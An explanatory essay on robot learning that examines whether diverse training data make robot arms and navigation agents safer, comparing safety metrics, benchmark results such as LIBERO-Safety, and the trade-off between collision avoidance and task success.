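# Does diverse training make robots safer? Generalisation, safety and task success in robot learning

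## The claim and what a reader needs to know about robot learning

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's movements from data instead of programming them by hand. The data may be recordings of the task done well or the robot's own trial and error, mostly in a physics simulator. Engineers often vary the lighting, the room layout, the weight of an object or the friction of a table, hoping the robot will cope with conditions it has not met before. They first did this to help robots complete tasks. Researchers began asking later whether it also makes a robot's movements safer, with fewer collisions and fewer broken limits.

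*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) claims that diverse training makes robots safer. The paper's benchmark is a set of simulated tasks, with fixed scoring rules, for robot arms that follow written instructions. The abstract states that high-diversity training "fosters safer trajectories", where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a robot passes through in one attempt at a task. It adds that task success "remains fundamentally bottlenecked" because the arms take clumsy paths or reach for the wrong object. The paper calls this combination a "generalization-safety tension". Its conclusion is milder, stating that more varied data improve safety but do not fully fix the clumsy paths and misread instructions. The claim is based on simulated tests of eight models.

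The question matters because these robot arms are meant to work outside the laboratory. Cui and colleagues have in mind places where people work close to the robot and obstacles move. An unsafe action there can do irreversible damage, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that no content filter can correct it afterwards the way one might catch harmful text. Developers already use varied training for other reasons, and they gain some protection if it also makes movements safer. Otherwise, a robot that completes its tasks in many different rooms may look safer than it is. Cui and colleagues warn that a test that counts only completed tasks can miss dangerous motion on the way to the goal.

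### How an arm learns to move a bowl past a bottle

A robot arm at a kitchen table might have to pick up a bowl and set it down next to someone's plate, with a glass bottle standing in between. The arm runs on a policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), for example, an arm was trained to push a puck across a table. Its policy received 52 numbers, including the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the puck, and returned seven, one adjustment per joint, about 25 times a second. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit.

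There are two main ways to obtain such a policy. One is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded trajectories called demonstrations. A person can record a demonstration by steering the arm round the bottle by remote control, or a motion planner, a program that computes a path from exact knowledge of the scene, can generate one. The most common method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given what the robot sensed at each moment. A policy cloned from careful demonstrations may well reproduce the detour round the bottle, but the training score measures only agreement with the recordings and does not penalise collisions as such.

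In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. A reward function gives each step a number, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a higher total. Peng and colleagues used one of the simplest possible rewards, which was 0 when the puck was close to its target and −1 at every other step. The policy learned manoeuvres that nobody had specified, such as pressing on one edge of the puck to tip it up before sliding it. The same reward at the kitchen table would not take the bottle into account, so an arm that shoved the bottle aside and arrived early would outscore one that went round it. Engineers can add penalties to the reward. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave a simulated hand 5 points for each goal it reached and took away 20 whenever it dropped the object.

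Trial and error also needs a great deal of practice. The Rubik's cube policy used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and random exploration on real hardware can break the robot or whatever is near it. For both reasons, researchers rely on simulators.

The models in LIBERO-Safety's physical tests are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Li and colleagues describe three parts that nearly all VLAs share. An image encoder turns the camera picture into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction ("put the bowl next to the plate"), and an action decoder produces the motor commands. Developers first train the image and language parts on pictures and text from the internet, then train the whole model on robot demonstrations, usually by behaviour cloning.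 The internet stage can teach a model what a bottle looks like but little about how to move an elbow past one, because web data contain few robot actions, as He and Xu (2026) note in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, their survey of 232 works. The model has to learn movements from demonstrations, which are slow to collect. He and Xu report that collecting about 130,000 demonstrations for the robot model RT-1 took 13 robots and 17 months. Simulated demonstrations are much easier to produce, which is one reason simulators matter for VLAs as well.

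### Why learned policies fail when conditions change

Suppose the bottle stood on the left side of the table in every demonstration. A policy could match all of them perfectly by always swinging the arm to the right, without using the bottle's position. If the bottle is then moved to the right, the arm hits it. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, describe current deep learning methods in general as brittle, meaning sensitive to shifts in their inputs.

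Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) measured this for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks on simulated pictures to locate an object on a real table. A network trained on pictures of the object without clutter was off by 1.5 cm on average when the real object stood alone, and by 7.2 cm when other objects stood around it. Adding clutter to the training pictures reduced the second error to 1.8 cm. For an arm that passes a bottle with a few centimetres to spare, the difference between 7.2 cm and 1.8 cm could decide whether it hits the bottle.

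Mistakes also compound. A small slip takes the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, the next action there is worse, and so on. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recounts a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that quantifies this. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, an episode lasts $T$ steps, and the cloned policy chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert would meet, then the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of $T^2\epsilon$. Roughly, there are $T$ chances to slip, each with probability $\epsilon$, and a single slip can spoil all the remaining steps, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra penalty.

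Later work shows that the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if an expert also labels the situations the learner gets into, provided that the expert can always recover from one wrong action at little cost. This condition matters a lot for safety, because an arm can recover from nudging a bowl but not from breaking a bottle.

Training in simulation adds another change of conditions, because a simulator differs from the physical world. This difference is called the reality gap. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) attribute it to many causes, including friction that simulators simplify, parts that bend, motors that respond late, batteries whose voltage drops under load, and camera noise that no renderer reproduces. At the kitchen table, a wrong value for the bowl's mass might make the arm overshoot, and a simplified outline of the bottle might show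 clearance where there is none. They distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is how much better or worse a given policy does in the simulator than on the real robot. Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the mismatch.

Reinforcement learning tends to widen the performance gap because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including movements that work only because of the simulator's errors. The milder outcome on the real robot is a lower success rate, meaning that the robot completes the task in a smaller share of episodes. Muratore and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which wrongly estimated physical parameters quickly make the motion unstable. They single out this case as dangerous for the human and the robot.

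### Domain randomisation

Instead of making the simulator more accurate, domain randomisation trains a policy across many simulated versions of the task, with appearance or physics drawn at random by the software. In one episode the table is green, the lamp hangs low and the bowl is heavy; in the next the table has a checker pattern, the camera sits a few centimetres to the left and the bowl slides easily. For each property the engineer sets a randomisation range, the span of values from which the software draws. Training aims for a good average over all the versions. A policy that relies on one particular friction value will do badly in most episodes, so training pushes it towards behaviour that works across the range. A policy with memory can also infer from the last few movements how heavy or slippery things are and adjust. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator,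 reality might look to the model like "just another variation".

The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. Its modern form dates from 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained networks on crude renderings with random textures and lights. The networks located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot using them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. In a preprint that October, Peng and colleagues randomised dynamics, varying 95 physical parameters that included the masses of the arm's links, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. On the real arm, a policy with memory trained this way succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy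 with neither memory nor randomisation failed in all 10 of its trials. In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of how widely to vary each parameter. Their method starts from a single simulated environment and widens a parameter's range whenever the policy performs well enough at the edge of that range. A robot hand trained with this method could solve a Rubik's cube.

These experiments are good evidence that variety helps robots complete tasks under novel conditions, meaning conditions absent from the training data. Memory accounts for part of Peng and colleagues' result, but randomisation has a large effect even without it. A memoryless policy trained with randomised physics succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, while one trained without randomisation succeeded in none of 10. Akkaya and colleagues used a simpler test, turning a block in the hand, to compare two policies with the same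 training time and settings. The policy trained with automatically widened randomisation ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row over ten trials on the real hand, and the one with narrower, manually set ranges averaged 2.7. (An even broader version reached 32, but it also trained for longer and with more computing power, so the improvement cannot be attributed to breadth alone.) The vision results show an even larger effect. Without randomisation, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was wrong by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

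The same experiments offer very little evidence about safety. Their main measures were centimetres of error, objects grasped, pucks delivered and goals reached in a row, none of which counts collisions with things the robot should not have touched. To protect their hardware, Akkaya and colleagues relied on hand-tuned limits on each motor's torque rather than diverse training, and they found that these limits prevented breakage better than their automated methods did.

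Domain randomisation is now one of several tools. He and Xu discuss it alongside grounding, which corrects the simulator with real measurements, and adaptation, in which the policy works out the actual conditions while it runs. They write that randomisation "supplies robustness at the risk of conservatism". How much it can do alone depends on the robot. *Physical AI* reports that policies for walking robots trained entirely in simulation, with randomised physics and learned models of the motors, now routinely work on real hardware without further training. Arms that handle objects are harder to train this way because contact, deformation and vision all differ from the simulator, so developers typically add some real data. *Physical AI* also adds detail to He and Xu's warning about conservatism, stating that randomisation ranges that are too broad produce cautious policies without fixing the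 failures that occur in use.

LIBERO-Safety applies this technique to VLAs. Its training set consists of collision-free demonstrations generated by a planner in scenes with randomised textures, lighting, camera positions, layouts and starting poses. The technique has changed in two ways since 2017. The policy now copies varied demonstrations instead of practising in varied simulated worlds, as it did in the work of Peng and Akkaya. Testing also takes place in new simulated scenes, so it doesn't show whether the policy transfers to the real world, a limit that Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

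### Two questions inside one claim

In the kitchen example, the arm may deliver the bowl and leave the bottle standing, deliver the bowl but knock the bottle over, or stop halfway and touch nothing until time runs out. The second attempt counts as a success if only the bowl is scored, and the third is a harmless failure. The number of collisions can therefore fall because the arm has become better at avoiding the bottle or because it has become more hesitant, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

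The claim in LIBERO-Safety therefore needs to be split into two questions: whether training diversity lowers harm under novel conditions, and whether it raises or lowers task success. LIBERO-Safety says that success stays limited because of clumsy paths and misread instructions, but not that diversity causes either, so the claim settles less about the second question than the word "tension" suggests. The early experiments give reason to expect that diversity raises success, at least when conditions change, while the warnings about over-cautious policies give reason to expect that too much diversity lowers it.

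## What counts as a safer trajectory

Suppose the kitchen arm delivers the bowl without touching the bottle, but the bowl passes two millimetres from it. This attempt would be rated safe if we counted collisions, but not if we measured distance. Researchers also measure contact force, accumulated penalties, time spent near a limit and smoothness of motion. A policy can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another, so saying that some kind of training makes robots safer means little without specifying the measure.

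### Six measures and what each one misses

Collision rate is the simplest measure of safety. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), a study of arms mounted on moving bases, defines it as the percentage of episodes with at least one collision, so an episode in which the arm hits a shelf five times counts the same as one in which it brushes the shelf once. *RoboEval* (2025) keeps separate counts of collisions between robot parts, collisions between the robot and its surroundings, and objects slipping from the gripper. Neither approach measures how hard the contact was. Both also need a rule about which contacts to forbid, since an arm cannot pick up a bowl without touching it. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gripper touch the object it has to move, but can count a violation if that object then touches a protected one.

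Contact force indicates how severe a contact is. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), where a robot hand learns a skill from one video of a person, a trial is unsafe if the robot presses on the table with more than 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms. Luo and colleagues register any contact above 0.1 newtons that lasts several frames, a threshold 200 times lower, so violation rates from the two studies are not directly comparable. Measuring force alone also leaves out harm that involves no hard contact. The simulator in *OopsieVerse* (2026) gives the robot and every object a health value and subtracts damage from impact, compression, pulling, temperature changes and spilled water. It would record damage to a laptop from a spilled glass of water even if the arm had only nudged the glass.

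Clearance is the distance from the robot, or anything it carries, to the nearest obstacle. Unlike contact and force, it registers near misses. But distance alone does not account for direction, and a dumbbell held above a pair of glasses is more dangerous than one resting beside them. Luo and colleagues address this by defining a protected volume around and above the fragile object. Distance also does not account for speed, and a five-centimetre gap that is ample for a slow arm may be too small for a fast one.

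Cumulative safety cost adds up a number for every unsafe or nearly unsafe step, so it reflects both how far the robot went into danger and how long it stayed there. Very different episodes can therefore have the same total. For example, two steps with a cost of 10 each and twenty steps with a cost of 1 each both total 20. Measuring time spent near a limit distinguishes these episodes (2 steps against 20), but ignores how far the robot went into danger.

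Smoothness usually means low jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Cui and colleagues report a version called log-dimensionless jerk,

$$2\ln v_{\max} - 3\ln D - \ln\int_0^D j(t)^2\,dt,$$

where $j(t)$ is the size of the jerk at time $t$, $D$ the duration of the movement and $v_{\max}$ its highest speed. The terms for speed and duration cancel the units of the integral, and a higher value means smoother motion. *RoboEval* groups jerk with its safety measures, but the link to harm is loose. An arm can knock over a bottle in one smooth sweep, while an emergency stop in front of someone's hand produces a lot of jerk.

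### Warnings, violations and four outcomes

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine several of these measures in *ForesightSafety-VLA*. They built 66 simulated scenarios by taking existing robot-arm tasks and adding a hazard, tightening a limit or requiring actions in a certain order. They tested policies on five types of robot, with 50 episodes for each combination of model, task and setting. Their software monitors excessive force, heat, closeness to obstacles and edges, the distance between two arms, and the order of actions.

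For each hazard $k$, the software computes a safety margin $q_k$ at every step. For obstacles, the margin is the actual gap minus the smallest allowed gap. A margin below zero is a violation, a margin from zero up to a second threshold, $\epsilon_k$, is a warning, and a margin of $\epsilon_k$ or more is safe. Suppose the smallest allowed gap to the bottle is 2 cm and $\epsilon_k$ is 3 cm. An arm 6 cm from the bottle has a margin of 4 cm and is safe. At 4 cm from the bottle, the margin is 2 cm, which is a warning, and at 1 cm it is −1 cm, which is a violation.

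Cost starts to build up in the warning zone, before any violation:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $g_k$ grows as the robot goes deeper into the zone, and $w_k$ is the weight of the hazard. Somebody has to choose the weights, so the total depends on a judgement about how serious a hot pan is compared with a narrow gap. The software also counts the steps on which at least one margin is below its warning threshold.

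Each episode has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot completed the task and whether it committed any violation. In a safe success, the robot completes the task without a violation. In an unsafe success, it completes the task but commits at least one violation. A safe failure leaves the task undone without a violation, and an unsafe failure leaves it undone with at least one. Warnings alone do not make an episode unsafe.

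Lyu and colleagues report full results for four policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a VLA, and ACT is a behaviour-cloning policy. RDT and Diffusion Policy generate actions by gradually refining random noise. The last two columns can be calculated from the other four.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
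| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| RDT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 29.4% | 48.5% |
| ACT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 37.5% | 54.4% |

### Are capable policies the dangerous ones?

A robot that completes few tasks can still be less safe than one that completes many. OpenVLA-OFT completed the most tasks and committed a violation in 21% of episodes, while ACT completed the fewest and committed one in 49%. ACT had a higher violation rate in both successful and failed episodes, so its poor record does not come from attempting more.

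Even ACT's safe successes ran closer to the limits than OpenVLA-OFT's. Lyu and colleagues weight each safe success by $e^{-\mathrm{CC}/T}$, which shrinks as the average cost per step rises. This lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score from 0.42 to 0.35 and ACT's from 0.20 to 0.12, so an average safe success keeps about 83% of its value for OpenVLA-OFT and 60% for ACT. They suggest that safety depends on the same perception, language understanding and control that task success requires, which seems plausible, since an arm that misjudges the position of the bottle probably misjudges the position of the bowl too.

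Other tests of robot arms mostly agree. *RoboPRO* (2026) compared three VLAs in cluttered scenes, and $\pi_{0.5}$ had both the highest success rate and the lowest overall collision rate, although a rival, X-VLA, hit the furniture less often. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the policy Cosmos3 completed about five times as many tasks as GR00T N1.7, and the unsafe share of successes was 71% for Cosmos3 and 79% for GR00T. (These shares are so high partly because every task in *SafeStage* offers a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal. They say little about how often a robot would do harm in an ordinary kitchen.)

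These comparisons do not show that diverse training data made the better policies safer. OpenVLA-OFT and ACT differ in architecture and pretraining, and Lyu and colleagues do not report how varied each policy's data were. Luo and colleagues call their comparisons between policies only descriptive, because the systems differ in training data, architecture, camera inputs and the number of actions they plan at once. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experimenter would have to train the same model on two equally large sets of demonstrations, one varied and one uniform, and compare the two resulting policies on the four outcomes.

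One trajectory is safer than another on the same task if it breaks fewer limits, breaks them less severely and spends less time near them. One policy is safer than another if, under the same conditions, it commits fewer violations and achieves at least as many safe successes. The definition of a safer policy includes safe successes because otherwise a robot that is switched off would count as the safest.

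### A robot that never moves

A motionless arm touches nothing, exerts no force and has zero jerk. If it starts at a safe distance from everything, it also accumulates no cost and spends no time near a limit. It then scores perfectly on all six measures. Its failure to do the task shows up only in the four outcomes, where every episode counts as a safe failure.

Something close to this happens in practice. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested three VLAs on household tasks without any training for those tasks. The models avoided violations in 78–83% of episodes and completed at most 1.8% of them. In half to four-fifths of the episodes without a violation, the robot never touched an object relevant to the task. The benchmark therefore reports how often the robot engages, meaning that it touches such an object at all, and how often it commits a violation once it has engaged.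 The overall violation rate is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

Further training on safe demonstrations raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s engagement from 41% to 84% and cut its violation rate among engaged episodes from 54% to 21%, which lowered its overall violation rate from 22.3% to 17.5%. An older model, $\pi_0$, also became safer once engaged, but it engaged so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. Someone who saw only the overall rates would conclude that the same kind of training had made one model safer and the other more dangerous.

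*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a similar case in driving. A simulated racing car gets one penalty point for every step in contact with a barrier, and it is trained to keep the total within a limit of 25 points per episode. The paper calls an episode with more than 100 points a catastrophe. On tracks it had not seen in training, a policy from a standard constrained method had a catastrophe in 1 of 40 episodes (reported as 2%). But its average return, the total reward per episode, was only about 0.10, which Tetteh and Fleming attribute to the car making almost no forward progress. They call this degenerate safety. The policy was not especially safe either, since 18% of episodes went over the 25-point limit. This may be partly because a car that barely moves can still rest against a barrier and get a point at every step.

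Their own method had catastrophes in 8% of episodes on the same tracks. They present it as the policy that actually drives, but its average return there was 0.07, also close to zero. It earned about 32 during training, but the reward then included a bonus for camera images that resembled safe driving, so that figure may not measure progress either. The 2% and 8% rates are therefore very weak evidence of which policy would be safer in a car that covers the distance.

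In an invented example, Policy A attempts the bowl task 100 times. Policy B behaves exactly like A in half of its episodes and stays still in the other half. Policy C always attempts the task and has become better at avoiding the bottle.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 60 | 30 | 65 |
| Unsafe successes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe failures | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Unsafe failures | 10 | 5 | 5 |
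| Collision rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Engaged episodes | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Collision rate among engaged episodes | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Policies B and C reduce A's collision rate by the same amount. However, the collision rate among engaged episodes shows that B is no better than A at avoiding the bottle, and B has only 30 safe successes, compared with A's 60. B's apparent advantage also disappears if people still want the same number of bowls delivered. To make 60 safe deliveries, B needs 200 episodes and has 20 collisions, as many as A. C needs about 92 episodes and has about nine collisions.

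The engagement measure does not detect freezing that happens after the robot has engaged with the task. If B picked up the bowl and then froze, all 100 episodes would count as engaged, and its collision rate among them would be 10%, the same as C's. B would still have fewer safe successes than C (30 against 65), but that count would not show why B fails, since an arm that wanders until time runs out produces the same numbers as one that halts. Telling them apart requires looking at the movements, as Cui and colleagues did when they noted "overly conservative halting" among the failures in LIBERO-Safety.

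Halting is sometimes the right decision. If a child reaches across the table, a safe failure is the best available outcome. Testers can use the four outcomes to tell a sensible stop from a needless one only if they know that the robot could have finished safely. Luo and colleagues checked every task and kept only those that a robot could complete safely.

### A robot that skims past an obstacle

Two arms can both deliver the bowl without a violation while one swings wide of the bottle and the other repeatedly enters the warning zone. Their collision rates and outcomes are identical, but the second arm has a higher safety cost and spends more time near the limit. Lyu and colleagues include these two measures to distinguish arms that anticipate hazards from arms that avoid them by luck.

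In one episode, a robot lifts a pot and commits a single brief violation, when its arm crosses a spatial boundary. The time measure, however, shows that the arm was in at least one warning or violation zone for 62% of the episode. It was too close to a source of heat for about 40% of the episode, though it never crossed the hard limit for heat.

A path that skims past an obstacle in simulation may be less safe on a real robot than its lack of violations suggests. If the simulator places a bottle a centimetre away from where the real one would stand, a near miss can become a collision, while a wide detour would still clear the bottle. Peng, Wang and colleagues ran matched tests in simulation and on a physical arm, with 30 episodes in each of twelve settings. Success rates in the two were strongly correlated ($r = 0.91$), as were rates of safe success ($r = 0.88$), but violation rates were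 barely correlated ($r = 0.09$). Some of that mismatch may come from the measurement, because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and a human operator judged safety on the real robot. Still, a small fall in a simulated violation rate is weak evidence about the physical robot.

A kitchen arm has to reach between objects, and if the warning zones are wide (large $\epsilon_k$), a skilful movement through a narrow gap accumulates as much cost as a careless one. Time near a limit is therefore most informative when comparing two policies in the same scene, if that scene also offers a wider path.

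### An episode that ends at first contact

Cui and colleagues stop an episode at the first violation and record it as a failure. Their collision rate is the share of episodes that end this way. This rule prevents one accident from being counted many times. It also rules out unsafe successes, because a robot that touches the bottle can't finish the task. However, an arm that grazes the bottle and would have recovered gets the same record as one that would have swept it off the table. If training taught arms to back off gently after a touch, this test could not detect the benefit.

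Other benchmarks let the episode continue. The safety monitor in *ManiGuard* records a violation without interrupting the robot. After the robot completes the task, Luo and colleagues hold it still and run the simulation for five more seconds, because an orange dropped onto a plate from too high can satisfy the goal for a moment and then roll away. In their tasks of this kind, 84% of successes left something unsafe behind. They assign each task to the earliest stage at which the robot should have acted differently, to avoid counting one mistake several times.

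### Sliding along walls or stopping at them

The simulator's rules can also change the result. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, studied agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings and succeed if they stop within three metres of the goal. In the usual setup, an agent that walks into a wall slides along it. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs the same agents on the same 1,839 routes with sliding switched off, so an agent that steps into a wall stays where it was.

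When sliding was allowed, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each of the six agents' successful episodes included contact with an obstacle. The first contact typically came 32–46% of the way through, so a test that ended at first contact would have missed more than half of the typical episode. Without sliding, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the most successful agent, OmniNav, dropping from 67.5% to 31.4%. Agents had reached their goals partly by scraping along walls. Of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results, only three state whether they allowed sliding.

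Judging safety by a single measure can be very misleading. When sliding was switched off for StreamVLN, with no change to its policy, the share of its successes with contact fell from 38.5% to 17.6%, but the average share of its steps that hit something rose from 6.8% to 41.4%. Many routes that had ended in success after a collision now ended in failure, so they no longer counted towards the first figure. The second figure rose because the agent kept pushing against the same walls.

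The earlier finding that skill and safety seem to go together for robot arms evidently does not extend to these agents, since those that follow directions better are not reliably better at avoiding furniture. OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding and the largest share of successes with contact. But the weakest agent, Seq2Seq, also had contact in 41.5% of its successes, and there is no clear trend in either direction across the six agents.

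Pham and colleagues then added a guard, a program that checks every forward step before the simulator carries it out. It vetoes a step if the depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance where the step would end, or if the agent has already tried that step from the same spot without making progress. After a veto, the guard normally turns the agent to the nearest heading with a clear path, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. To avoid trapping the agent, the guard lets doubtful steps through after three depth-based vetoes in a row.

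Without sliding, the guard removed 62–98% of collision steps across five agents and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, mostly by freeing agents that had been stuck. With sliding, success changed by at most one point in the four agents tested, while successes without any contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. So agents can collide less without completing fewer tasks. In tests of each veto alone on one agent, ETP-R1, the two gains had mostly separate causes. The veto on repeated steps raised success from 50.5% to 57.6% and left contact-free successes unchanged at 29.1%. The depth veto raised contact-free successes to 39.2% but success only to 52.9%.

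Whether the guard reduces collisions depends on how they are counted. For OmniNav without sliding, it cut collision steps from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but the number of separate collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.3 because the guard broke long pushes against a wall into several short touches. Whether one long push is worse than several short touches depends on what the robot touches and how hard, but the simulator records only that an obstacle shortened a step. The simulated buildings also contain no moving people, and Pham and colleagues have not tried the guard on a physical robot.

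## Kinds of training diversity and the argument that they make robots safer

Engineers can add diversity to the kitchen arm's training by changing the tablecloth, the weight of the bowl or the route round the bottle. These changes protect against different accidents, and some protect against none. Whether diverse training makes robots safer therefore depends on what varies between training episodes.

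In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort changes to a task by their effect on a robot that follows written instructions. A change is visual if it alters the camera images at the start, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A new tablecloth is only visual, a heavier bowl that looks the same is only behavioural, and a bottle in the arm's way is both visual and behavioural. They built the scheme to describe tests, but it works equally well for training data.

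Behavioural diversity matters most for safety. Purely visual diversity trains a policy to act the same way whatever the image looks like, but avoiding a bottle requires the policy to act differently when a bottle is in the image.

### Seven kinds of diversity

| Kind | What varies | An accident it could prevent | An accident it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Textures, lighting, camera position | Under a new lamp, the arm misjudges where the bottle is and hits it | The arm brakes too late, because new table textures teach nothing about braking |
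| Physics | Mass, friction, motor delay | A heavy bowl makes the arm overshoot into the bottle | The arm follows a path that runs straight through the bottle |
| Layout and obstacles | Positions of objects, clutter, things in the way | The arm hits a bottle that stands in a new place | A greasy bowl slips out of the gripper |
| Motion shape | Routes to the same goal | After a nudge, the arm drifts off its usual path and into a shelf | The arm picks the one route that the bottle now blocks |
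| Tasks and objects | Instructions, things to handle | The arm crushes an unfamiliar paper cup | The elbow hits the bottle on the way to a familiar cup |
| Robot bodies | Arm length, joints, gripper | A new arm with a longer forearm sweeps into the shelf | A child reaches across the table and the arm keeps going |
| Behaviour of other agents | Movements of people, vehicles or other robots | The arm moves into the path of a reaching hand | The arm drops a bowl that is heavier than it looks |

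The physical properties worth varying depend on the robot. Muratore and colleagues report that most papers on walking robots emphasise the terrain and contact with the ground, while drones benefit from simulated gusts of wind. Varying some properties makes no difference. An idealised ball, for example, rolls the same way whatever its mass, so randomising the mass does not vary the motion.

Variety in motion is easy to confuse with variety in layout, because a robot usually changes its route when an obstacle moves. The Avoid task, which *DIA* (2026) uses as a test, varies the motion but not the layout. People steered the tip of a robot arm across a field of six fixed obstacles 96 times, passing each obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The policy's only inputs are the position of the tip and its own previous action, so even if it learned every recorded route, it could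 not detect that an obstacle had moved.

Diversity of robot bodies matters because a demonstration may show what the hand should do but not what the rest of the arm should do. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) describes a test in which a policy learned to turn on a tap from demonstrations that included obstacles but no information about the arm's joints. Adding the obstacles raised task success by only 2.4 percentage points, because the demonstrations could show how to keep the gripper away from them but not how to keep the elbow away.

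Other agents are the hardest to vary realistically. Cui and colleagues include moving obstacles and simulated human hands holding objects (462 hand-object pairs). Their scene description sets in advance the range of paths that the obstacles and hands can follow, so the training probably doesn't include a person who pulls back or leans in because the arm is approaching.

LIBERO-Safety combines most of these kinds. Its software can generate 7,603 scenes with 953 different objects, and its planner varies the motions by choosing among five variants of each key pose. Cui and colleagues use "physical variation" to mean changes in layout and starting pose, not in friction or mass. If a model trained on this mixture collides less, that result alone does not show which kind of diversity reduced the collisions.

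### Diversity, quantity, quality and coverage of hazards

The quantity of a training set is the number of demonstrations, and its diversity is how much they differ. Quality is how well and how consistently the demonstrators perform the task. Hazard coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations include hazards that change the right action and show the right action in response. A training set can be high in any one of these and low in the others.

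In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of the training data while keeping its quantity fixed. They drew three equally large training sets from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings from one type of robot. The first set came from a tenth of the scenes, the second from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test, and the third from a tenth of the episodes in every task. After the same further training, the three models scored on average 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 out of 1 on four tasks that included pouring water and folding shorts. The third set was the most varied and produced the best model, although fewer of its episodes showed the skills needed for the test (59%, against 71% in the second set). The score measures completed actions and not collision avoidance, so this is evidence about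 task success only. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and Agia (2026) used a numerical measure of variety to pick demonstrations from a larger pool, and training on these selections led to higher success than training on random ones.

The quality of demonstrations can matter more than their quantity or diversity. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment, robomimic, in which 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill led to lower success than 200 from one experienced operator. Shi and colleagues distinguish between different routes, which can be useful strategies, and different speeds along the same route, which mostly add noise. According to *Geometric Entropy* (2026), even variety in routes helps only up to a point, which depends on the task and the model.

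Diverse training data do not necessarily contain hazards. *VLSA* (2025) notes that in LIBERO, the older benchmark on which LIBERO-Safety builds, objects rarely collide with the arm. A policy could train on every LIBERO task and get almost no practice in avoiding collisions.

Suppose a developer can train the kitchen arm on one of three sets: 500 near-copies of one motion, 50 different motions, or 500 varied motions in scenes without obstacles. The bottle always stands in the same place in the near-copies, and in a different place in each of the 50 different motions.

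The 500 near-copies provide quantity, and probably quality, but they all show the same detour round one bottle. A policy trained on them may be very reliable only while the bottle stays in the same place. The 50 different motions contain a tenth as much data, but the detour changes whenever the bottle moves, so the policy could learn to adjust its path to the bottle's position, although fifty examples may well be too few to learn this reliably. The 500 varied motions without obstacles are both numerous and diverse. They teach the arm many ways to reach the plate, but no example shows which way to choose when a bottle is present. If the scenes contain harmless objects beside the path, the training may even teach the policy to disregard objects.

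So if the policy alone has to keep the arm off the bottle, the 50 motions seem to be the best choice, despite being the smallest set. Similarly, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* that detailed 3D vision helps recent policies cope with new arrangements of a task, but does not by itself enable them to go round an obstacle that was absent from the demonstrations.

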